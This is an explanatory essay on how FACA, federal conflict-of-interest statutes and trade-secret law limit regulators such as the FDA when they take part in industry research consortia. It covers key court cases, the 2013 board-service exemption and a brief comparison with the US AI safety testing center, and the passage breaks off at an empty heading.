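# Legal and ethical limits on a regulator's participation in industry consortia

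## What limits a regulator's part in an industry consortium

A consortium is a standing group of companies and other organizations that share research under a common agreement. Government regulators often take part, usually by sending scientists to advise on the work. In the United States, laws and ethics rules limit this participation. They cover who may advise a federal agency and how openly, what private interests an official may hold, and what an official may reveal about the companies under review. Much of the experience with these rules comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold and has promoted joint research among drug companies since 2004.

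Before spending years testing a drug, a company wants to know what evidence the FDA will accept. The FDA wants data that only the companies hold, because better safety tests depend on it. Both have practical reasons to cooperate, but the agency must later judge the same companies' products. An FDA scientist who has spent three years helping a group of companies build a test may find it hard to tell one of them that its results are not good enough.

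### How joint safety research works

Liver damage is a simple example. The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), a report on the slowdown in new medicines, cites one drug company's estimate that liver toxicity alone had cost it more than $2 billion in failed trials over a decade. Suppose five companies have each had a few drugs fail this way. A blood test that gave early warning would help all of them, but no company has enough cases to show that the test works, so they pool their samples and results. They usually need a convener, an organization (most often a nonprofit) that sets up and runs the consortium. If the project succeeds, any drug maker can use the test. This kind of research is precompetitive, meaning it concerns shared methods and knowledge, is tied to no company's product and favors no participant. The FDA's view matters from the start because a test that the agency will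 not accept as evidence is worth much less to the companies.

Some joint projects come closer to the limits on a regulator's role. The FDA's report describes a trial to find out whether digital mammography was more accurate than film, which would take 40,000 patients, more than any one company could manage. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol, and the companies shared the costs with the National Cancer Institute. The pooled results would answer the general question, but each firm could also use the results from its own product to compete, and the FDA had helped design the study that would produce them.

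The 2004 report launched the FDA's *Critical Path Initiative*, a national strategy for changing how companies develop, test and manufacture medical products. The agency argued that the science of testing had not kept up with discovery, and it asked industry, universities and government to build better shared tools, such as computer models and biological markers of harm. The FDA called itself "ideally positioned to bring together the stakeholders."

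Part of the FDA's case was that its reviewers see every company's products, including the failures, while company scientists see only their own. The details of most failed programs never become public. This access makes the agency a valuable but risky partner for a consortium.

A regulator's participation in a consortium raises four separate concerns. Companies might advise the agency in private, with nobody there to argue the other side. An official might stand to gain personally. An official who helps run the group might owe it a loyalty that conflicts with the duty to the public. And the agency, or the people in it, might come to depend on the industry's money. Different rules deal with these concerns, though they are easily lumped together as "conflicts of interest," and an arrangement that satisfies one rule can still break another.

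### Secret or one-sided advice

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to address secret and one-sided advice. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that Congress was concerned that advisory groups had multiplied and were operating inconsistently and without transparency. A Senate committee warned at the time that, without public scrutiny, such groups could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on federal decisionmakers.

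FACA applies to a consortium only if the consortium is an advisory committee. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), the title that contains FACA, defines an advisory committee as any committee, panel, task force "or other similar group" that the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice or recommendations. The definition excludes groups whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, so one outside member is enough to bring a group within the act. It also excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates.

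An agency with an advisory committee takes on several duties:

- Before the committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that sets out the committee's purpose, duties, expected costs and likely number of meetings. Most committees end after two years unless the agency renews them.
- The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented," and the agency must guard against inappropriate influence by any special interest or by the official who appoints the members.
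- The agency must publish notice of each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The FDA does so at least 15 days ahead.
- Meetings are open. Members of the public may attend, and may speak or file statements within reasonable rules.
- The committee must keep detailed minutes of who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded.
- A federal officer must approve the agenda and chair or attend every meeting, and may adjourn it in the public interest. The committee cannot meet without that officer.

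The committee's role is normally advisory only, and federal officials make the decision.

These duties fit a consortium badly, though they suit a panel that spends a day debating one drug. Companies that wanted to compare unpublished data on failed drugs would have to let in competitors and reporters, unless the agency closed the session and gave its reasons in writing. They would also have to include other points of view, even though the group exists to pool company data. The Federation of American Scientists' *How an Obscure Law Shapes the Way the Public Engages* describes how the administrative burden leads some agencies across government to avoid any process that could trigger the act.

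An agency can lawfully take part in a consortium without bringing it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, follows the courts in reading the Act's term "utilized" narrowly, to mean that an agency actually manages or controls a group. Its rules also exempt groups that meet to exchange facts or to offer individual advice. FDA scientists can therefore generally attend a consortium's meetings and answer questions, provided that somebody else runs the group. But the public then has no right to notice, minutes or a seat at meetings where companies may have a good deal of influence over what the agency later accepts.

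### Private interest, divided loyalty and industry money

A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids executive branch officials to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the official's own. So do those of an organization the official serves as director, officer, trustee or employee, and those of a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. Giving advice is a form of participation, so an official can break this law without making the final decision.

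The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (1992) defines a particular matter as one that focuses on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons." Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways qualify, but a change in how the tax authority calculates depreciation affects too many people to count. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest, though the dollar amount is irrelevant. An FDA scientist who owned shares in the company that makes a new liver test would have an obvious conflict of interest if asked to decide whether the agency should accept it.

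The usual remedy is recusal, which means not taking part in a decision because of a conflict or earlier involvement. Most officials do not have to file anything to recuse themselves, although the regulations recommend a written record. They can also sell the interest or obtain a written waiver in advance, which requires a finding that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect their work. Outside experts on FACA committees can receive a looser waiver if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

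Recusal works well for an occasional conflict, but an official whose conflict covers most of their work would have little left to do. In that case the agency can require the official to give up the conflicting interest.

An official can have divided loyalties without standing to gain personally. A director or officer of an organization has a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act in its interest. Section 208 covers part of this problem by treating the organization's financial interests as the official's own, which makes serving on a consortium's board especially difficult. Under an impartiality rule that covers weaker ties, officials should stay out of a matter involving specific parties if they have certain relationships with one of them and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality.

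In one example from the regulations, an FDA employee's spouse takes a salaried job at a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The approval will not affect the spouse's pay or job, so section 208 does not apply, but the employee must still go through the impartiality procedure before working on the review. Active participation in an organization, such as chairing a committee, creates the same kind of tie, but paying dues does not. The impartiality rule is much less strict than section 208, which is a criminal law, because the agency can let the official take part if the government's interest in having that person outweighs the doubt about their impartiality.

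The law restricts industry payments to individual officials more tightly than industry funding of agencies. Section 209 of title 18 makes it a crime for most officials to accept a salary, or a supplement to one, from anyone but the government for doing their government work, and a crime for anyone to pay it. A consortium therefore cannot top up the salary of an FDA scientist whose official duties include advising it. The ethics regulations also bar most gifts from companies that the employee's agency regulates. But Congress can fund the agency itself through user fees paid by the companies it regulates. It did so in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review. Congress is the main check on that dependence, because it sets the terms and renews the law every five years.

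### What officials may reveal

A regulator's staff may not share much of the information that makes the regulator useful to a consortium. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, what they learn on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or confidential figures. The penalty is removal from office and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A provision of federal food and drug law separately forbids anyone to reveal trade secrets obtained through the FDA's review work or to use them for personal advantage.

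In the liver test example, suppose the five companies ask an FDA scientist whether a certain blood marker is worth pursuing. The scientist may know from a confidential file that a sixth company tried it and failed. The scientist cannot tell them this, but can give general advice. In 2004, the FDA said it drew on its experience with all applications without passing on proprietary information from any of them. This is probably harder than it sounds, because in a field with only a few competitors, even a mild warning against the marker could be enough for the others to guess what happened. Consortia avoid some of this difficulty by working with data that the companies contribute.

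### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered toward the interests of the industry it oversees. It has several forms, and the rules above deal with some much better than others.

The most familiar way for an industry to influence a regulator is through material reward, such as money, gifts or the prospect of a job. The law is strongest here, but section 208 applies to officials who are negotiating with a future employer, not to those who merely hope the industry will hire them one day.

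A shared outlook is harder to prevent by law. Officials who trained in the same fields as company scientists, and who work with them on the same problems for years, may come to see the industry's difficulties as their own without being paid to. FACA's requirement of balance helps a little, but only where FACA applies. It can also be hard to tell whether officials agree with the industry because they share its outlook or because the industry is right. In a 2004 report, the FDA described rising costs and failed drugs in terms that many companies would have endorsed, and it set out to help. But it also rejected calls to lower safety standards and argued for better tests instead.

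The remaining form is dependence on industry for information. A regulator that gets most of its information from companies can judge little beyond what they show it. A consortium could make this worse, since companies that choose which data go into a new test also shape the standard for their later products. It could also help by letting officials compare results from many firms. In either case, the FDA has some protection because companies must submit their data for review before they can sell a new drug in the United States.

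### Regulators and testing institutes

That protection depends on the power to refuse. The FDA can halt a human trial and reject an application. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them, can report what it finds but usually cannot block anything.

The US example is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center was known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its stated role is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. SSTI reported that when the Commerce Department renamed the center and changed its priorities in 2025, it planned for the center to make voluntary agreements with AI developers. The White House's framework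 for testing the most advanced models is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finalized it in August but had not made it public.

Undue influence at the FDA could put a dangerous drug on sale, while at a testing institute it would affect which models the staff examine, how thoroughly they examine them and what they publish. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements also has more reason to keep developers happy, since a company that dislikes one report may not cooperate with the next.

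Such a body has influence mainly through what it publishes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The center still does some public work. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for one type of evaluation. But the ABC News report's concern about independence is pressure from inside the government, and rules that Congress and ethics officials wrote to limit the influence of private interests offer little protection against it.

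## The 1989 food safety panel and the reach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act

FACA's duties apply only to a group that an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. Whether a consortium meets that test determines whether FACA gives the public a right to see what it tells a regulator. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the leading case on outside panels, the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether FACA covered a group of scientists advising the FDA about food. As in a consortium, a private scientific organization stood between the agency and the experts.

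### The contract and the panel

In March 1988 the FDA asked for bids on a contract to give its food safety center "expert, objective counsel" on food and cosmetics. Two organizations bid. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represented seven biomedical research societies, offered to assemble temporary panels of experts to work on the FDA's questions. The FDA had not asked for panels, and the other bidder did not propose any. FASEB won the contract in June.

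Under the contract, the FDA would order work in pieces. Task Order No. 3, issued on September 30, 1988, concerned the food safety issues likely to matter over the next decade. By this point FASEB was required to "assemble an expert panel of scientists," drawn as appropriate from universities, industry, consumer groups, government and professional associations. The panel would report to FASEB, which would review the work and then submit a report to the FDA.

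FASEB chose seven experts, none of them a full-time government employee. They first met on January 11-13, 1989, and let the public into only part of the meeting. Just before the meeting began, the publication Food Chemical News sued the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young. Two consumer organizations, Public Citizen Health Research Group and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, joined the suit. They argued that the panel was an advisory committee, so the FDA had to ensure that its meetings were open to the public and its membership was balanced.

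Both sides accepted that FACA did not cover FASEB itself. When Congress passed the act, its negotiators wrote that the act did not apply to organizations with federal contracts. The two sides disagreed about whether it covered the seven people FASEB had brought together.

### The first ruling

Judge Oberdorfer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiffs in *Food Chemical News v. Young* on March 8, 1989. He found that the FDA had established the panel, because Task Order No. 3 gave FASEB no choice about how to obtain the advice. He did not think it mattered that FASEB had the idea first. FASEB had written to the panel's members that it was setting up the group at the FDA's request.

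Oberdorfer also found that the FDA was utilizing the panel, because any advice that reached the agency would be the panel's rather than FASEB's. FASEB had assigned a director, an administrative assistant and a secretary to draft a report from the panel's discussions and revise it as the panel directed. The FDA would see a draft before FASEB's supervisors did. FASEB's board could check that the report was complete, well written and scientifically valid, but it could not substitute its own opinions. If FASEB's executive director found an error and the panel refused to correct it, FASEB could only withhold the report and breach its contract.

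The FDA relied on *Lombardo v. Handler* (1975), which held that FACA did not cover a National Academy of Sciences committee working under a contract with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Oberdorfer thought that arrangement was different because the EPA had let the Academy decide how to do its study, and the Academy would issue the report as its own.

### The Supreme Court narrows "utilized"

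Three months later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Since 1952, the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association to rate potential nominees for federal judgeships. The committee kept its investigations and reports confidential. The Washington Legal Foundation sued to obtain the names under consideration, the reports and the minutes, and Public Citizen joined the suit.

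Nobody argued that the government had established the committee, so the case depended on whether the Justice Department had "utilized" it. In the ordinary sense of the word, it plainly had. But Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, called "utilize" "a woolly verb" and thought a literal reading would give absurd results. For example, presidents who consulted their own political party about cabinet appointments would have to put a federal employee in charge of the meeting and publish the minutes.

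Brennan noted that FACA borrowed heavily from a 1962 executive order, which covered committees that an agency had formed and those it used "in the same manner as a Government-formed advisory committee." Three administrations had worked under that order without applying it to the bar association's committee. The association had formed the committee privately and took no federal money for it, and officials could not put it under "strict management." Congress added the words "or utilized" to FACA late in the drafting, and Brennan read them as a modest extension meant to cover groups that "quasi-public" organizations such as the National Academy of Sciences formed for the government.

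The Court admitted that the question was close. It was swayed by its wish to avoid deciding whether Congress could regulate how a president takes advice on judges. An agency seeking advice on food safety raises no such constitutional problem, so there was a reasonable argument for confining the decision to its facts.

### The reversal

The plaintiffs in the food case made roughly that argument on appeal and lost. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote the 1990 opinion reversing Oberdorfer. She read *Public Citizen* as a general limit on the act. "Established" meant that the government had formed the group. "Utilized" could cover a group formed by others, but only if its ties to an agency were so close that officials could strictly manage it.

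The FASEB panel met neither condition, on these facts:

- FASEB had proposed the panel in its bid.
- FASEB alone had selected the members.
- FASEB set the agenda and scheduled the meetings.
- FASEB would have reviewed the panel's work.
- FASEB, and not the panel, was to prepare the final report and present it to the FDA.

FASEB was also a private contractor without the "quasi-public status" that Brennan had described. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

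Oberdorfer and Ginsburg considered the same contract, but he focused on whose opinions would reach the FDA and she focused on who ran the group. She gave little weight to the clause in Task Order No. 3 that had settled the matter for him. On her reading, a group can supply nearly all of an agency's outside advice on a subject without being subject to FACA, as long as someone other than the agency manages it.

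In *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the same court found that an agency can have considerable influence over a panel without controlling it. The EPA had hired a consulting firm to run a peer review of its draft report on benzene and cancer. The agency set the questions, suggested 24 scientists and kept the right to approve the final selection. The firm picked four people from the EPA's list and two from its own database, and the EPA accepted all six. EPA staff took an active part in the meeting, but the firm ran it and wrote the report.

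The court held that FACA did not apply. It reasoned that influence, even significant influence, "is not control," and it considered what the EPA had done rather than what the contract would have allowed. It also cited an earlier case in which Justice Department employees had served on a group without making it subject to the act. That point is probably the most useful part of the decision for a regulator that wants to send scientists to a consortium.

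The same reasoning applies to meetings that no agency has paid for. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) described a case in which a judge found that FACA did not apply to meetings of chemical manufacturers and environmentalists with the EPA, because there was no evidence that the agency had arranged or controlled them.

### Exclusions and exemptions

The General Services Administration's rule for agencies, which it rewrote in December 2025, keeps the courts' test of actual management or control. The current text, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), also gives examples of groups and meetings that fall outside the act. Several could describe a consortium's dealings with a regulator:

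- committees that non-federal bodies create and the executive branch does not actually manage or control
- groups whose attendees give officials individual advice
- groups that meet to exchange facts or information with officials
- workshops, roundtables and small expert meetings that "do not involve regular meetings and collective recommendations"
- meetings with existing groups, such as trade associations, that already have views to share
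- meetings where an agency gives its views to the private sector or helps it write guidance for itself

The last item covers much of what FDA scientists do when they tell companies what evidence a new safety test would need. This is advice from the government, whereas FACA concerns advice given to it.

The rewrite was part of a deregulation drive. In its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), the General Services Administration said it wanted to remove "unnecessary language." The older text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gave "a contractor or private organization" as examples of non-federal bodies. The new text drops the examples, almost certainly without changing the meaning. The removal of older guidance from the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, may matter more to consortia. That guidance explained that "individual" advice could come from organizations as well as people. If five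 companies each sent a representative to speak for the company, the agency would have five individual opinions. This reasoning probably still holds.

Congress has made exceptions of its own. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that FACA covered a National Academy of Sciences committee that was revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals. The holding followed from Brennan's remarks about quasi-public organizations. Congress amended the act that December. An agency may now use advice that an Academy committee developed under an agreement with it only if no agency managed or controlled the committee and the Academy certifies that it substantially followed a separate set of requirements. These include naming proposed members so that the public can comment, balancing the membership, and generally opening to the public the sessions where the committee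 gathers evidence from outsiders. The committee can still deliberate in private. A consortium could adopt many of these requirements voluntarily.

Congress can also exempt a single group from FACA. Stuessy and Marchsteiner give the example of a partnership against health care fraud that brings together health plans, federal and state agencies, law enforcement and anti-fraud organizations. Under 42 U.S.C. § 1320a-7c, which provides for the partnership, FACA "shall not apply." This is the cleanest solution for a government that wants to found a consortium and also receive its collective advice, but it takes an act of Congress.

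### One consortium in four versions

Suppose the five drug companies that pooled their liver data now want the FDA to accept their blood marker. The same company scientists could advise the agency under any of four arrangements.

| Who forms the group | Who runs it | What the FDA receives | Does FACA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit | The nonprofit picks members and sets the agenda. FDA scientists attend and answer questions. | A joint recommendation | No. The FDA neither formed the group nor manages it. |
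| A nonprofit | An FDA official picks members, sets the agenda, runs the meetings and edits the report. | A joint recommendation | Yes. The FDA "utilizes" the group because it has actual control. |
| The FDA | The FDA invites the scientists every month. | A joint recommendation | Yes. The FDA "established" the group to get its advice. |
| The FDA | The FDA holds one workshop. | Each scientist's own opinion | No. The advice is individual. |

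FACA would open the meetings of the group that the FDA invites every month to the public, because the FDA is in charge of it, but not those of the group that the nonprofit runs, even if both sent the agency the same recommendation. The FDA's main drug safety consortia depend on this distinction.

An arrangement can move from one row of the table to another. If the nonprofit gave the FDA a veto over new members, *Byrd* suggests that FACA would still not apply as long as the agency left the veto unused. The court acknowledged that the answer might change if the agency used it. If the same scientists returned to the workshop every quarter and ended each session by agreeing on a list of acceptable markers, the FDA would have an advisory committee without a charter.

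The hardest case to spot would be a gradual one, because the consortium's written agreement would stay the same. Companies that need the FDA's approval have good reason to defer to the FDA scientist at its meetings, who might end up setting the agenda without anyone having decided on it.

### Buying advice out of public view

Judge Williams objected in his partial dissent in *Byrd* that the test lets an agency avoid FACA by paying someone else to assemble the experts. The EPA had proposed the panel, set its questions, suggested members and kept a veto, and its lawyer had more or less admitted that this was standing practice. Williams thought this amounted to establishing a committee. He argued that a contractor chooses members with the veto in mind, just as presidents consider senators' opinions when they nominate judges.

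When FACA does not apply, the public can lose timely access to a panel's documents. Daniel Byrd, the plaintiff and a consulting toxicologist, learned of the benzene meeting from a public notice, attended it and spoke twice. He had asked three times for the comments the panelists wrote beforehand, but he received them about four months after the meeting. Had FACA applied, he should normally have had them by the day of the meeting, when he could still have responded to them.

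Ginsburg had replied in the food case that contractors are subject to procurement rules, including rules for finding and resolving organizational conflicts of interest that could impair their objectivity. The conflict-of-interest laws also bind any federal official who takes part, whether or not FACA applies. And agencies already avoid some consultations because of FACA's paperwork, and would probably avoid more if the act covered every contractor's panel.

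The reply is a reasonable answer to concerns about bias but a weak one to concerns about secrecy, because procurement rules do not require meetings to be open to the public or critics to be invited. The rules also apply only when there is a contract, so a nonprofit that convenes drug companies on its own initiative, without selling the government anything, is covered by neither the procurement rules nor FACA.

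### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the Energy Department assembled a group of experts without using a contractor, and lost a court challenge over it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists to write about climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Their July 2025 report questioned the severity of global warming. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that the group had sent its work to the EPA in May. The EPA allegedly used it to justify proposing to rescind the endangerment finding, its formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare.

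The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on August 12, 2025. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that the government had hidden the group's existence for months and made only the report public. It also alleged that Wright's department had chosen every member for skepticism about climate science. Congress had both abuses, secrecy and one-sided membership, in mind when it passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972.

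Since the secretary had formed the group, the government could not rely on the management-or-control test. It argued instead that the group had merely met to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts rejected that defense on September 17, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. On January 30, 2026, he entered judgment that the group was a federal advisory committee and had given the department substantive policy "advice and recommendations," as quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund.

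The plaintiffs' victory was limited. A week before the judgment, Young had granted part of their request to force disclosure of records. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he then found that disclosure had remedied the injury, and he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. The declaration came six months after the report, which shows that FACA can expose a secret committee but that an agency may already have benefited from its advice by then.

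### The FDA's own expert panels

In 2025, under Commissioner Martin Makary, the FDA tried a different way around its formal committees and began convening what it calls expert panels. Topics have included antidepressants in pregnancy, hormone therapy for menopause, food allergies and testosterone treatment for men. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that these panels are different from advisory committees and not subject to FACA (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026).

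The FDA forms the panels itself, so it cannot make FASEB's argument. Its best defense is that the panelists give individual advice. The agency's description of the panels closely fits that defense: "individual experts may offer their recommendations for regulatory action." The FDA also livestreams the sessions and invites the public and the press to listen, whereas the Climate Working Group was secret.

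Critics doubt that this is enough. Craven's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (2026) reports an argument by Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who work on drug regulation and law at a Boston hospital. They say the FDA's recent expert panels resemble advisory committees but differ from them in critical ways, and that relying on the panels may break the law. Public Citizen, which took part in both 1989 cases, objects in its newsletter that FDA leaders hand-pick the members and pay too little attention to conflicts of interest and range of expertise (Worst Pills, Best Pills News, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2025). It adds that the agency can use panels to advance a decision it already favors, such as removing warnings from menopause drugs.

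Whether FACA applies depends largely on what a panel produces. Young ruled against a group that had written a joint report containing policy advice. A panel that meets once, takes no vote and signs nothing has a stronger case for exemption, especially under the General Services Administration's new wording. But if an agency invites only people who agree with one another, their separate opinions will amount to a collective recommendation, even if they never formally make one, and the exclusion for individual advice does not require a balanced panel. The agency also makes the first decision about whether FACA covers its own panels. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that when the law creating a group does not settle this, the decision usually falls to the agency head or the courts.

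One advantage of a formal committee is that the agency checks its members for conflicts of interest. GAO reviewed 17 meetings of FDA committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025, with about 29 members invited to each. The FDA's checks led to 15 recusals. The agency also granted one waiver for a financial conflict, and seven times it let a member take part despite concerns that they might not appear impartial. But the formal process also has gaps. More than 13 years after a law required it, the FDA had still not finalized its guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts. GAO did not examine the expert panels.

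Meanwhile, the FDA's formal committees have met much less often. Worst Pills, Best Pills News counted 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 from January to November 6, 2025, with two more scheduled. George Tidmarsh, who led the FDA's drug center for part of 2025, reportedly called meetings on individual drugs "redundant" and a lot of work for both the company and the agency. His view could explain much of the decline, so the decline is not proof that expert panels replaced the committees. FACA does little to address the decline, whatever its cause, because it regulates the committees an agency uses but does not generally require the agency to consult one.

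Another case could test how much a court will do about advice that an agency has already used. Keller and Heckman's *HHS and USDA Face New Legal Challenge Over 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* reports that the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine sued the health and agriculture departments on August 19, 2026, over the new federal dietary guidelines. The suit alleges that the departments relied on a "Secret Panel" of outside reviewers, some with ties to the meat and dairy industries, without following FACA. The plaintiffs want the guidelines withdrawn, a much stronger remedy than the records and declaration that ended the climate case.

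## Federal officials on outside boards

An agency can keep a consortium outside FACA by letting someone else run it. Conflict-of-interest law determines whether an agency employee may help run it by sitting on the board. In November 1996 the Justice Department concluded that section 208, a criminal statute, generally forbids this even when the agency has sent the employee there. The opinion answered a question from the FBI, but it affected agencies across the government for the next 16 years.

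### The FBI's question

Agencies had long assigned employees to serve, as part of their government jobs, on the boards of nonprofits whose work overlapped with the agencies' own, such as professional associations and scientific societies. Until 1996, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Government Employees Serving in Official Capacity in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013), neither that office nor the agencies involved thought that section 208 prohibited the practice. Their view was understandable, since the employees had no money of their own at stake.

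The FBI's general counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether FBI staff could serve on outside boards in their official capacities. *Service on the Board of Directors of Non-Federal Entities* (1996), the office's reply, starts from section 208's rule that an organization's financial interests count as those of its directors, so even an unpaid director who would lose nothing if the organization went bankrupt has a conflict.

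The Justice Department's lawyers had applied this rule in 1994 to an official's proposed appointment to the board of an organization called Connie Lee. They concluded that a director could not do agency work on particular matters that affected the organization's finances. State law gave the director a fiduciary duty to the organization, which competed with the loyalty every federal employee owes the government.

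In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered FBI employees who serve on outside boards as part of their official duties. Because that service is government work, an employee who votes on the organization's budget is taking an official act that affects its finances, and 18 U.S.C. § 208 treats the organization's financial interests as the employee's own. Recusal would hardly help, because so much of a board's work involves the organization's money.

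The lawyers thought this followed "inevitably" from their earlier opinions, and their reading of the statute is hard to fault. But it oddly made the law stricter for a director whom the agency had chosen and could supervise than for an employee who joined the same board privately. The private director could vote on the organization's budget, because the vote would not be a government act, and only had to stay out of agency matters that affected the organization.

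### Statutes, releases, waivers and liaisons

The opinion left agencies several ways to take part in outside organizations. Congress could authorize board service by statute, in which case the official would owe a duty only to the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to Service by Executive Branch Employees* (1998) reviewed the Justice Department lawyers' experience with such laws. Some statutes expressly contemplated the service, as with a US-India fund for cultural and scientific cooperation. The authority for officials to join the board of the Bank for International Settlements, through which central banks cooperate, was less explicit. The lawyers found it partly because the president has broad power to negotiate with foreign governments. An agency that wanted a seat on the board of a drug safety consortium would have had more difficulty showing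 that it had such authority.

The organization could also release the official from fiduciary duty if state law allowed it, but this rarely happened. Other directors have reason to refuse, since they would be sharing decisions with someone free to put another party's interests first.

Most agencies that kept employees on boards did so by granting individual waivers. Other agencies refused waivers or rarely granted them, often because they were uncomfortable waiving a criminal law. The Office of Government Ethics heard complaints that agencies treated the same organization differently, so a scientist at one agency might join a society's board while a scientist at another had to decline.

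An agency could avoid the problem without a new law, waiver or release by appointing a liaison, an employee who advises the group as an official duty but is not a member. A liaison can attend meetings, explain the agency's views and report back, but has no fiduciary duty to the organization and holds none of the posts listed in section 208.

This gave agencies a strong reason to have staff serve as liaisons rather than directors. Some would probably have preferred that anyway, since even before 1996 several agencies rarely or never let staff serve as directors, for budget, policy or management reasons. For others, the change was a loss. Nonprofits and federal employees later described cases in which people resigned from boards or turned down positions because of section 208.

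### The 2013 exemption

The Office of Government Ethics can exempt financial interests from section 208 if it finds them "too remote or inconsequential" to affect the integrity of officials' work. It first asked Congress to change the law, in 2006, but Congress did not act. In August 2010 John Berry, director of the government's personnel office, wrote that the law's restrictions isolated federal scientists from their fields and were especially hard on researchers whose promotion depends partly on their standing among other scientists. That December the White House science office told agencies to remove barriers to serving on the governing boards of professional societies.

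The exemption, 5 CFR 2640.203(m), took effect on April 5, 2013. It allows an employee to take part in a particular matter that affects the finances of a nonprofit the employee serves as an officer, director or trustee, provided the service is "solely in an official capacity." It also covers an employee who is seeking such a post or has arranged to take one. The exemption applies automatically, without a waiver.

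The Office of Government Ethics argued that the conflict of loyalties identified in 1996 was "more theoretical than real." An agency reviews an assignment before it begins and generally approves it only if the organization's interests agree with the agency's. If a real conflict appears later, the agency can limit the employee's role or order them to resign from the board.

This is a good argument for scientific societies, which were the main concern of the people asking for the change. A federal chemist on the board of a chemistry society will rarely have to choose between the society and the government. The argument is weaker for a consortium of companies that the agency regulates. The agency and the companies may agree for years that a better safety test is needed, then disagree about whether the one they have built is good enough. The safeguard also depends on the agency noticing the conflict,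 which may be difficult for officials who have spent years on the project.

The exemption goes further than the FBI's question required because it covers a director's work at the agency as well as on the board. Section 208 therefore no longer stops a director from helping to decide whether the agency should give the nonprofit a grant. Some agencies had forbidden this as a condition of their waivers, and they may still forbid it.

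### Objections and remaining limits

Most of the 64 comments on the proposal strongly supported it, and 42 came from nonprofit associations, many of which stood to gain from it. *Barrier Between Public Service and Nonprofits Falling*, a press release from the public employee advocacy group PEER, said that many more federal specialists might become involved in professional societies.

One of the few critics thought federal employees should not serve on nonprofit boards, because nonprofits are not accountable to the public. Another worried that an official's presence would look like an endorsement and give a nonprofit an unfair advantage over businesses selling the same services. This commenter wanted the government to publish a list of approved organizations. The ethics office replied that board service did not necessarily imply endorsement, and that agencies and nonprofits varied too much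 for a single list to work.

An organization that supported the exemption raised the objection most relevant to industry consortia. It warned that some nonprofits might be "dominated by corporate members" who could influence the officials on their boards, and it wanted agencies to post online the name of each nonprofit and the employee's role and term of service. The ethics office answered that employees must be able to rely on a regulatory exemption without waiting for their agency to publish information or do anything else.

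That point about how exemptions work is reasonable, but it does not address the risk of corporate influence. Section 208 does little to address it either, because it attributes the nonprofit's own financial interests to a director, but not those of its member companies. In a drug safety consortium, the companies' interests are likely to be much larger than the nonprofit's.

Several limits remain:

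- The exemption does not cover for-profit organizations, or employees who serve on a nonprofit's board privately.
- It does not authorize an agency to assign anyone to a board. The agency must find that authority elsewhere.
- It does not change the fiduciary duty that a director owes under state law.
- Separate rules restrict fundraising by officials acting for the government. Many agencies had used their waivers to forbid directors to raise money for the nonprofit, and the ethics office expected them to keep similar limits.

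### Technical standards bodies

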